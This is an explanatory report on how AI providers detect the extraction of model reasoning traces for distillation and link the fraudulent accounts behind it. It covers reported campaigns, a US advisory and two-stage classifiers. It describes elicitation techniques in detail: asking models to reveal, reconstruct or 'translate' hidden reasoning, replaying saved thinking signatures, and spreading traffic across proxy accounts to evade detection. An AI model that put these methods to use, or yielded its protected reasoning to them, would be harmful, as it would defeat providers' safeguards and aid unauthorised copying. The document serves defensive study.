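# Detecting the extraction of AI reasoning traces and linking the accounts behind it

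## What is extracted, and what a provider can see

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its responses. Some customers save these exchanges, each made up of a request and its response, in bulk and use them to train a competing model, which the providers' terms forbid. Many of them want the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Providers cannot see what a customer does with saved responses, so they have to infer the customer's purpose from the traffic.

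That inference involves detecting whether a request or an account is extracting reasoning. It also involves detecting whether several accounts belong to one operator, because large-scale harvesting usually uses many accounts at once.

### Distillation and the value of a trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An operator collects prompts, for instance a few hundred thousand programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the responses. The operator then fine-tunes the student on the saved pairs: training continues until the student gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that the teacher wrote. For a prompt q and a response of n tokens, the usual training loss is

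−[log p(x₁ | q) + log p(x₂ | q, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

averaged over all the pairs. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic, in a September 2026 report on the misuse of its Claude models, keeps the word "illicit" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy a model's capabilities without authorisation.

The loss helps explain why a student learns more from a trace than from an answer. If a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 replies only "21", a student trained on that reply has one number to imitate. The trace contains the divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21), and each step is a training target that carries over to other pairs of numbers. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives this example and reports that traces on harder problems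 also contain checks of intermediate results and abandoned approaches, which a polished answer leaves out. Traces can also be long; OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

There is some experimental support for this. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher that scored 72% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a student that reached up to 52% after training on the teacher's traces. Changing how the teacher picked its tokens produced traces that still led mostly to right answers but were less useful for training. This lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, and the student's score dropped to as low as 40%. When ordinary random variation lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student still scored about 52%. Because the teacher's answers were equally accurate in both cases,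 the difference between the students' scores must come largely from the wording of the traces. This evidence is indirect, since a direct test would train one student on traces and an identical student on answers alone.

### Summaries and thinking signatures

Providers have mostly stopped showing the raw trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it left the trace out of API responses but still charged for it, as Willison pointed out at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Customers can get a summary instead. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summary and offers no setting that returns the original trace. Its newer models omit the summary too unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request, and may ask to verify the customer's organisation first. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes a similar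 abbreviated output for the Gemini models.

When the trace is hidden, a model that pauses to use a tool, such as a search engine, still has to resume its reasoning when the result arrives in a new API call. The provider therefore gives the customer a protected stand-in for the trace, called the thinking signature. The customer's software sends it back with the next call, and the server restores the trace. Anthropic's documentation describes the signature as an encrypted copy of the trace, while its September report describes it as a reference that the API looks up. The difference hardly matters for detection, because in both cases only the provider can recover the trace from the string the customer holds. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* documents an encrypted equivalent, and OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items.

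The weak point is that the model can read the restored trace and may repeat it. Some requests try to make it do so, while others ask it to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Both are forms of reasoning elicitation, meaning requests intended to make a model reveal or reconstruct its trace so that somebody can save the result as training data.

Providers have responded by tying each signature to the context in which it was issued. On Anthropic's recent models, the API can reject a request if the customer has altered the conversation before the signature, and a few of those models issue signatures that work only in the customer's own account and any accounts linked to it. OpenAI drops a reasoning item if it is submitted under another organisation or to an incompatible model, and on its newest models also after certain edits to the history. It lists these removals among its safeguards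 against distillation. Providers can count these mismatches, and a signature that appears in two accounts is a hint that the accounts are connected. A mismatch can also be innocent, since developers edit conversations and move between accounts.

### The route from a laboratory to the API

A laboratory that cannot buy access openly tends to use a proxy service, also called a transfer station, which resells access by passing its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it says that the laboratories it has caught generally used these proxies. The proxies have plenty of other customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper on this shadow market, attributes the market's growth to regional restrictions and to prices that individual researchers and students cannot afford. It also notes that providers'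 terms prohibit reselling keys, the credentials that accounts use to send requests. A proxy's customer may therefore be breaking the rules without distilling anything.

The laboratory's software sends a prompt to the proxy service, where a program called a dispatcher chooses a key for it from a pool of accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes central systems that make this choice by availability and remaining quota. The request then enters the provider's own API, or reaches the model through a cloud company or an aggregator (a service that offers many companies' models through one connection). The response returns by the same path. According to Anthropic, proxies open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and they also use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a key in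 the pool may belong to a victim.

Proxies often keep copies of what passes through them, and some sell the copies. This matters for detection because a laboratory can then obtain training data without writing any prompts. The proxy acts as a relay, forwarding requests that independent users wrote for their own reasons, so a provider that reads those requests will see genuine tasks from real people.

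### What the provider can log

The record builds up in stages, and an operator can spoil each of them.

| Stage | What the provider can record | What spoils the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Name, e-mail address, organisation, country, results of identity checks | False identities, disposable addresses, stolen accounts |
| Payment | Card or billing account, type of plan | Virtual or stolen cards |
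| Arrival of a request | Time, key, network address, request metadata such as client software and end-user labels | Rented home internet connections that mask the origin, proxies that strip or rewrite metadata |
| Model's work | Prompt, model and settings, response, token counts, refusals | Agreements not to retain content |

Much of the useful evidence lies outside the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes campaigns to particular laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and mentions shared payment methods and coordinated timing in one campaign. Help Net Security, reporting on a US government advisory, lists round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. None of these signs is conclusive, since an honest company's overnight batch job can also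 run without idle periods.

When customers reach a model through a third-party cloud, its developer can lose much of the information in the first three rows. The cloud company signs up the customer, collects the payment and receives the connection, and the developer learns only what the cloud passes on. Aggregators add another layer between the customer and the developer. The advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), warns that aggregators automatically obscure user metadata and that operators spread their traffic over several routes so that no single company sees enough of it. That is why model providers, clouds and aggregators are advised to pool their intelligence, as MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports.

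A provider has less of the information in the fourth row when it agrees not to keep content, as under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option. In principle an automatic filter can still examine each request as it passes, but the provider cannot compare today's prompt with one that another account sent last month, or run an improved classifier over old traffic. It should still have times and token counts, if only because it needs them for billing.

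### Why the two problems come apart

An operator has a reason to prefer many quiet accounts to one busy one. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) models a distiller with K accounts that send T queries each. Under ordinary sampling, the gap between the student's loss on the harvested data and its loss on fresh data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). This rate depends only on the total number of queries, so the operator can keep T at the level of a normal customer and raise K. Diao and colleagues conclude that a detector watching one account at a time will miss such a pool, because each account in it looks benign.

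Suppose an operator runs 200 accounts, and each sends 15 requests a day for a fully worked solution to a mathematics problem, among a hundred or so unrelated requests. The operator collects 3,000 worked solutions a day. Keen students and tutoring applications often send 20 or 30 requests for worked solutions a day, so the provider flags only accounts that send more than 50. It flags none of the 200. Lowering the threshold to 14 would catch them all, but it would also flag those students and applications.

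The provider can also compare the accounts with each other. All 200 phrase their requests in the same unusual way, which weakly suggests a link, though a popular study application could explain it. All the problems come from one public collection of 50,000. If 200 unrelated students picked from it at random, the day's 3,000 requests would form about 4.5 million pairs, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the same problem. That makes about 90 repeats, and real students would produce more, because they favour the same well-known problems. The provider finds no repeats, so somebody is working through a single list and dividing it among the accounts.

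The link does not prove extraction, since a textbook publisher with 200 keys could leave the same pattern. But the provider can now ask the first question about the whole pool, where a total of 3,000 solutions a day on one subject looks very different from 15. Anthropic makes the same point with an example prompt similar to ones it has seen. The prompt describes a data analyst role and looks harmless, and it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

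Conversely, an account with no partners may openly try to elicit reasoning, and a developer may do so innocently while debugging an application. Anthropic's documentation warns developers that some of its models might refuse such requests, which suggests that ordinary developers make them.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to a campaign, and a detector gives these results (again invented):

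| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 180 | 20 |
| Legitimate accounts | 998 | 98,802 |

The detector catches 180 of the 200 real cases, so its recall is 90%. It wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 legitimate accounts, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 1,178 accounts it flags, 180 are real cases, so its precision is about 15%. Precision is low even though the other two figures look good, because legitimate accounts outnumber the others by 499 to 1. To raise precision to 90% at the same recall, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.02%.

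Most detectors produce a score, and the table above shows results at only one threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any detector that achieves the results in the table has an AUC of at least 0.89, yet about 85% of the accounts it flags at that threshold are innocent. A high AUC in a balanced experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a provider's live traffic.

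Linking is harder still if the provider compares every account with every other. 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, of which 19,900 consist of two campaign accounts. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 500,000 false links. The provider would get far fewer if it started from a seed account, one it has already identified as part of the campaign. It would then make 99,999 comparisons, 199 of them with other campaign accounts, and the same error rate would produce about ten false links.

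## What providers and governments report about real campaigns

Most public knowledge of these campaigns comes from the companies whose models they targeted. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to extract their models' capabilities. Anthropic followed with a letter to two US senators in June and a long report in September. Also in September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. None of them published the traffic behind the accusations, but they gave enough figures to compare the disclosures and make some basic calculations.

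### The February disclosures

OpenAI had been complaining privately about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, since shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI declined at the time to give details of its evidence. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. In passages that The News quotes from Reuters, OpenAI says that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where the traffic came from. It also says that DeepSeek staff wrote code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reading of the memo, reports that OpenAI had also detected new methods designed to evade its defences. The reported statements give no volumes, so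 it is unclear whether the accounts supplied a full training run or a few experiments.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The signal was an instruction telling Gemini which language to write its reasoning in. Google interpreted this as an attempt to get the full reasoning trace instead of the usual summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google concluded that the operator wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

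Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk" to the traces, but it doesn't report how many of the 100,000 prompts obtained a trace before the protection took effect. It also doesn't identify the operator, the period or the number of accounts. Google says such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world, whereas every other disclosure discussed here concerns China. Ars Technica, in *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026), described the publication as a self-assessment that casts Google as both the victim and the hero.

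In a post on 23 February, Anthropic became the first to both name the laboratories involved and give figures. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic identified the company through request metadata and infrastructure, and found that the traffic's timing matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

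Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, on subjects from coding and data analysis to computer vision. It used hundreds of accounts of several types, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In a later phase, Moonshot turned to reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

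DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but reasoning was a main target from the start. Its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. They also asked Claude to grade other outputs against fixed criteria and to produce inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which looked to Anthropic like load balancing by a dispatcher. Anthropic then used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the laboratory.

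The post gives no start or end dates for any of the three campaigns, so a daily rate can't be calculated. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges across "hundreds" of accounts do imply heavy use over the whole campaign, with an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

### Larger campaigns in the summer

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* lists the targets as agentic reasoning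 (planning and acting over many steps), software engineering and long tasks.

In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, a much larger number than before. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba saved the results as training data for three generations of Qwen. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The accounts came from two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts disguised using home internet connections, disposable e-mail addresses and virtual cards.

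The June and September figures are hard to reconcile. Their periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If the June letter counted every exchange up to 5 June, at least 122 million more must have taken place between 6 June and 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible given the peak, but it is more than three times the June letter's average of 640,000 a day. The account numbers are also hard to compare because the September report does not repeat the figure of 25,000 or give the size of the second pool. Anthropic doesn't say whether the difference arose because traffic grew, because it later traced older traffic to Alibaba or because it changed how it counted.

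Moonshot appears again in September, with over 23 million exchanges between May and July. Some of these came from its own customers. Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude and displayed Claude's responses as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a proxy network of 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges and later extracted the reasoning by submitting saved thinking signatures in new sessions.

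DeepSeek similarly looked for customers using its models through outside coding tools and relayed requests from selected ones to Claude Opus. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February.

As with any relay, a detector that reads these prompts sees genuine tasks, and the request that later extracts the trace may arrive separately.

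Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, rotated through 273 accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in June that passed through the part of Zhipu's software that cleaned captured traces, and more than 3 million Zhipu exchanges altogether in the same ten days. Most of the 3 million also served to clean material Zhipu had already distilled. Over 17 days in June and July, Zhipu's exchanges totalled more than 3.4 million.

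The phone manufacturer Xiaomi sent over 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April. It replayed conversations between its own MiMo models and their users, many of whom had reached the models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Most of the traffic began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather the conversations.

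These totals count all exchanges attributed to a company, not just stolen reasoning traces. Zhipu used Claude for grading and cleaning, and Alibaba also used it to develop training infrastructure. All of these uses may break Anthropic's rules, but a classifier trained to recognise reasoning elicitation probably would not flag a request to tidy up a paragraph.

The report gives no campaign total for two other companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company that has no obvious connection to MiniMax. Because the shell company sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not to MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect exchanges.

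### The load on each account

Where Anthropic gives exchanges, accounts and a period together, the average load follows by division.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, cleaning of traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
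| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |

The Zhipu row assumes that the 273 accounts carried all the cleaning traffic.

A limit of 200 exchanges a day would have caught the average account in the first two rows and missed it in the other three. Lowering the limit far enough to catch Moonshot's relay would make it useless, because a developer who gives Claude one modest programming task can pass six calls in a few minutes, as every tool result takes another API call. Even the top row's average of 850 a day is not conclusive. It amounts to one request about every 100 seconds around the clock, and a company with a moderately popular chatbot would send more. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also notes that business customers' heavy workloads can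 produce some of the same signals.

The averages also don't show how long each account lasted. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts handled about 56 relayed requests each over the whole ten days. If each account had worked for only one day before the proxy replaced it, it would have handled about 56 requests that day instead of 6. An account that sends six requests for Moonshot may also send hundreds for other customers. In February Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic.

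Moonshot's relay sent nearly 30,000 requests a day across the whole pool of accounts. That is a lot for one undeclared customer, but a provider would see the total only after linking the accounts.

### From linked accounts to a named laboratory

Much of the evidence that connects accounts identifies only the proxy service. A shared card shows who paid for the accounts, and synchronised traffic shows that one dispatcher was probably distributing the requests, but neither shows whose requests they were. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that treated such a pool as a single operator would attribute three laboratories' exchanges to one.

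Separating them requires a signal that comes from the laboratory rather than the proxy. Alibaba's fixed instruction is a good example, since the laboratory's own software added it to each request and it would look the same from any account. But an operator can vary the wording, and one laboratory that Anthropic does not name sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique, before it began a larger campaign.

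Metadata that matches named employees is stronger evidence of identity than anything in the prompts, but it depends on operators being careless. According to Help Net Security, operators now remove identifying information from their requests. An operator who did this thoroughly would be less likely to appear in a disclosure, so the campaigns with the most convincing attribution may not be typical of the rest.

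MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release is suggestive, but many ordinary developers also try a new model on its first day, so the speed alone proves little. A simultaneous switch by many supposedly unrelated accounts would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic reports only the share of traffic that moved. The fit with MiniMax's product roadmap is also weak evidence on its own. Anthropic used it as confirmation after metadata and infrastructure had already pointed to the company, and it couldn't support a much stronger conclusion than that.

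Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in its attributions and says that industry partners corroborated some of the February ones after observing the same actors on their own platforms. For a dating-app fraud described in the same September report, Anthropic lists internet domains, a network address and app names that other companies can look up. It gives no such list for the distillation campaigns, so outsiders cannot repeat the attributions and have to trust them. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding the list, such as not showing operators which traces to remove.

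### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also say distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it, which is a stronger claim about its importance than any provider made in February.

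The totals are very rough. Anthropic's September figures alone add up to about 190 million exchanges on Claude, all between March and July. The advisory mainly contributes a broad set of accusations, listing the models that each company took data from and the skills it wanted. It accuses StepFun, for instance, of using nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model.

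The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but three of the twelve were released later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Grok 4, released in July, is borderline.

The connection to V3 and R1 is weaker still, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 (February 2025), the Gemini 2.5 previews (spring) or Claude Sonnet 4 (May) came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but in describing DeepSeek they date R1 to early 2025 and do not mention an update. Two more entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used for its models.

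DeepSeek may still have distilled the models, and the agencies may have merged records from different periods under one heading. But the list cannot support the claim that these twelve models helped train the original V3 and R1, which is a reason to treat the other lists with some caution. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on.

The advisory also states that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Freifeld reports that US restrictions imposed on 12 June led Anthropic to disable its Fable and Mythos models worldwide, and by 23 July commentators were already arguing over K3. That timing is tight, but a laboratory could still have added Fable data late in training. Anthropic's September report, however, describes the campaigns it attributed as aimed at Opus-class models, and says the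 vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests in the ten-day episode went to Opus.

Comparing the disclosures shows some of what each one misses. According to the agencies, Alibaba was distilling Claude in late 2025 and StepFun was doing so by early 2026. Anthropic's February post names neither company, and the September report still omits StepFun. The agencies in turn leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic may have seen the missing campaigns but not yet been confident enough to name the operators. Either way, the published totals are minimums. They cover only the patterns that somebody found in the traffic, so they cannot show what share of all extraction was caught. They also don't show how many innocent customers the same methods flagged, a gap that Anthropic began to address with classifier results in October 2026.

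The advisory also can't be treated as fully separate confirmation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities, so the agencies may have been working partly from the same evidence.

### Replies from China

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, nor did Alibaba in June. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

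China's Commerce Ministry replied at more length on 9 September, calling the advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American firms had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. In a longer version of the statement, published in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also called the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair terms imposed by dominant firms. It further complained that Washington was using its security agencies to intervene in ordinary commerce, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

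The argument about double standards is somewhat persuasive against loose talk of distillation as theft, but less so against the actual accusation. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and object to the fraudulent accounts, the proxies and the evasion of controls. Chinese developers who publish their models for general use have also given a permission that Anthropic withholds. In its statement, the ministry denies the allegations about the accounts in general terms and does not offer another explanation for the traffic.

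Commentators have also questioned the motives behind the accusations. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calls the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says that Chinese companies progressed through lawful data and better algorithms. SenseTime was itself among the accused three months later. Chen and Zhang also mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors who had accused it of training on their books without permission. This is a fair point about consistency, but it has no bearing on who operated the accounts.

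Anthropic has interests at stake. In its June letter it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and close loopholes in chip controls, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public while rivals undercut its prices. Independent evidence is therefore desirable, but it is scarce. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims against K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations instead. They made these comments in July, before Anthropic described Moonshot's relay.

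### How much distillation contributed

American officials do not fully agree on how much laboratories gain from harvesting another model's outputs. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. But he also said that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals and compete by being cheaper, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is a more modest assessment of the gains than the September advisory's phrase "critical core" suggests.

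Claims about DeepSeek have become more definite as others have repeated them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used its data. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1. Just Security says it is clear that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", and cites the February disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Those disclosures are evidence of extraction, but they do not measure how much it improved any model.

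The most detailed sceptical estimate is in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which a developer of the open Olmo models wrote in response to Anthropic's February post. The essay dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a large model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens.

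Even so, the essay gives two technical reasons for not calling distillation a crucial factor. Training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which data helps is a research problem in its own right. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. Most of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which have to come from the model in training, so a laboratory cannot collect them from Claude.

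The September figures weaken the part of this argument that rests on volume. Assuming the same exchange lengths, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic in July are no longer negligible. Some of that traffic was not training data, and its exchanges may be longer or shorter than assumed. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the report does not include the experiments. The two technical objections do not depend on volume. Testing them would require training the same Qwen or Kimi model with and without the harvested exchanges, and no laboratory has published that comparison.

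## Deployed classifiers for requests that elicit reasoning

To stop reasoning elicitation as it happens, a provider needs a classifier. This is a program that reads each request, often with the response, and estimates the chance that someone is extracting the model's reasoning. The task is hard because a laboratory building a training set and a teacher preparing a lesson can send the same request. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI companies, lists the common methods of extracting reasoning and notes that each also has harmless uses.

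### What the classifier has to separate

Elicitation falls into four broad types, and honest customers have reasons to send something close to each of them.

| Type of elicitation | Example from a campaign | Honest request that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the hidden trace | Moonshot submitted saved thinking signatures and asked Claude for the reasoning behind them | A developer wants to know why an agent picked the wrong tool |
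| Reconstruction after the answer | DeepSeek asked for the reasoning behind finished answers | An auditor asks what supports a credit decision |
| Reasoning moved into the visible reply | Alibaba's software told Claude to write out its reasoning before answering | A tutoring product shows students every step |
| Disguise as another task | One operator asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning | A user translates or reformats an old conversation |

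A classifier can be strict with direct and disguised requests, because they are usually for the protected trace itself and few honest customers need that text word for word. A developer who is refused the trace while debugging an application can often use the summary instead.

A classifier can block far fewer requests for reasoning in the visible reply than requests for hidden traces without affecting legitimate users. Developers were asking models to work step by step long before providers hid any traces, because this often makes the answers more accurate, and a tutoring product that gives only answers is not much use. Frontier Model Forum describes operators who ask for reasoning on difficult science problems, or on an image or a PDF, and save the prompt, the answer and the reasoning together, but a publisher of worked solutions would save the same three things.

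Asking a model to reconstruct its reasoning after it has answered is an intermediate case. The explanation may differ a good deal from the trace that led to the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. Auditors and teachers also want this kind of explanation.

The provider holds the hidden trace, so in principle it can compare the trace with the visible reply. A close match would show that the trace had leaked, even if the request looked innocent. The comparison wouldn't help much against reconstruction or visible reasoning, where the model writes new text.

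### How a two-stage classifier works

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier against distillation, according to a report by the news agency ANI in The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes two classifiers trained to recognise direct and indirect attempts to obtain the full reasoning. Neither article explains what each stage does.

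Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system for stopping people from getting dangerous information out of Claude, which can serve as an analogy for detecting requests that elicit reasoning. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe needs little extra compute because the model produces these activations anyway. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute required.

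Some invented figures show why a provider would use two stages. Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of extraction requests and 5% of legitimate ones. The second stage then confirms 95% of the escalated extraction requests and wrongly confirms 2% of the escalated legitimate ones. The overall false-positive rate is 5% × 2% = 0.1%, and the recall is 98% × 95%, or about 93%. The second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only about a twentieth of the traffic. It cannot catch extraction requests that the first stage missed, so the provider has to set the first threshold low and tolerate many false alarms there.

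*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind arrived at a very similar arrangement for its misuse probes. The review also describes how Anthropic replaced a system that judged inputs and outputs separately with a classifier that judges each response in the context of the whole conversation. Attackers had got past the older system by scattering a harmful request across innocent text or by having the model write its reply in a form that meant little without the question. With the new classifier, the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half. A distillation classifier also needs context, because a translated trace may look like any other text if the classifier sees only the reply.

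Good results from classifiers that detect requests for dangerous information are weak evidence that the same design can recognise distillation from a single exchange. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a misuse classifier can learn to recognise the subject. But a worked solution to an algebra problem is harmless in itself, and the harm comes from a customer using several million of them to train another model.

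### Anthropic's October figures

Anthropic published its first results on 12 October 2026. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, gives the result as an equivalent 10- to 100-fold reduction in extracted reasoning tokens.

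According to KultureGeek, Anthropic measured the tokens extracted on its own platform. The company can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose that distillers took 110 units of reasoning a day before the new safeguards, and Anthropic recognised 100 of them. If it recognises only 1 unit a day afterwards, it reports a fall of 99%. The true fall is 90% if the unrecognised part stays at 10 units, but only 63% if operators switch to a method Anthropic doesn't recognise and take 40 units that way. The reported range is wide, but nothing in the reports of the post suggests that it allows for unrecognised extraction.

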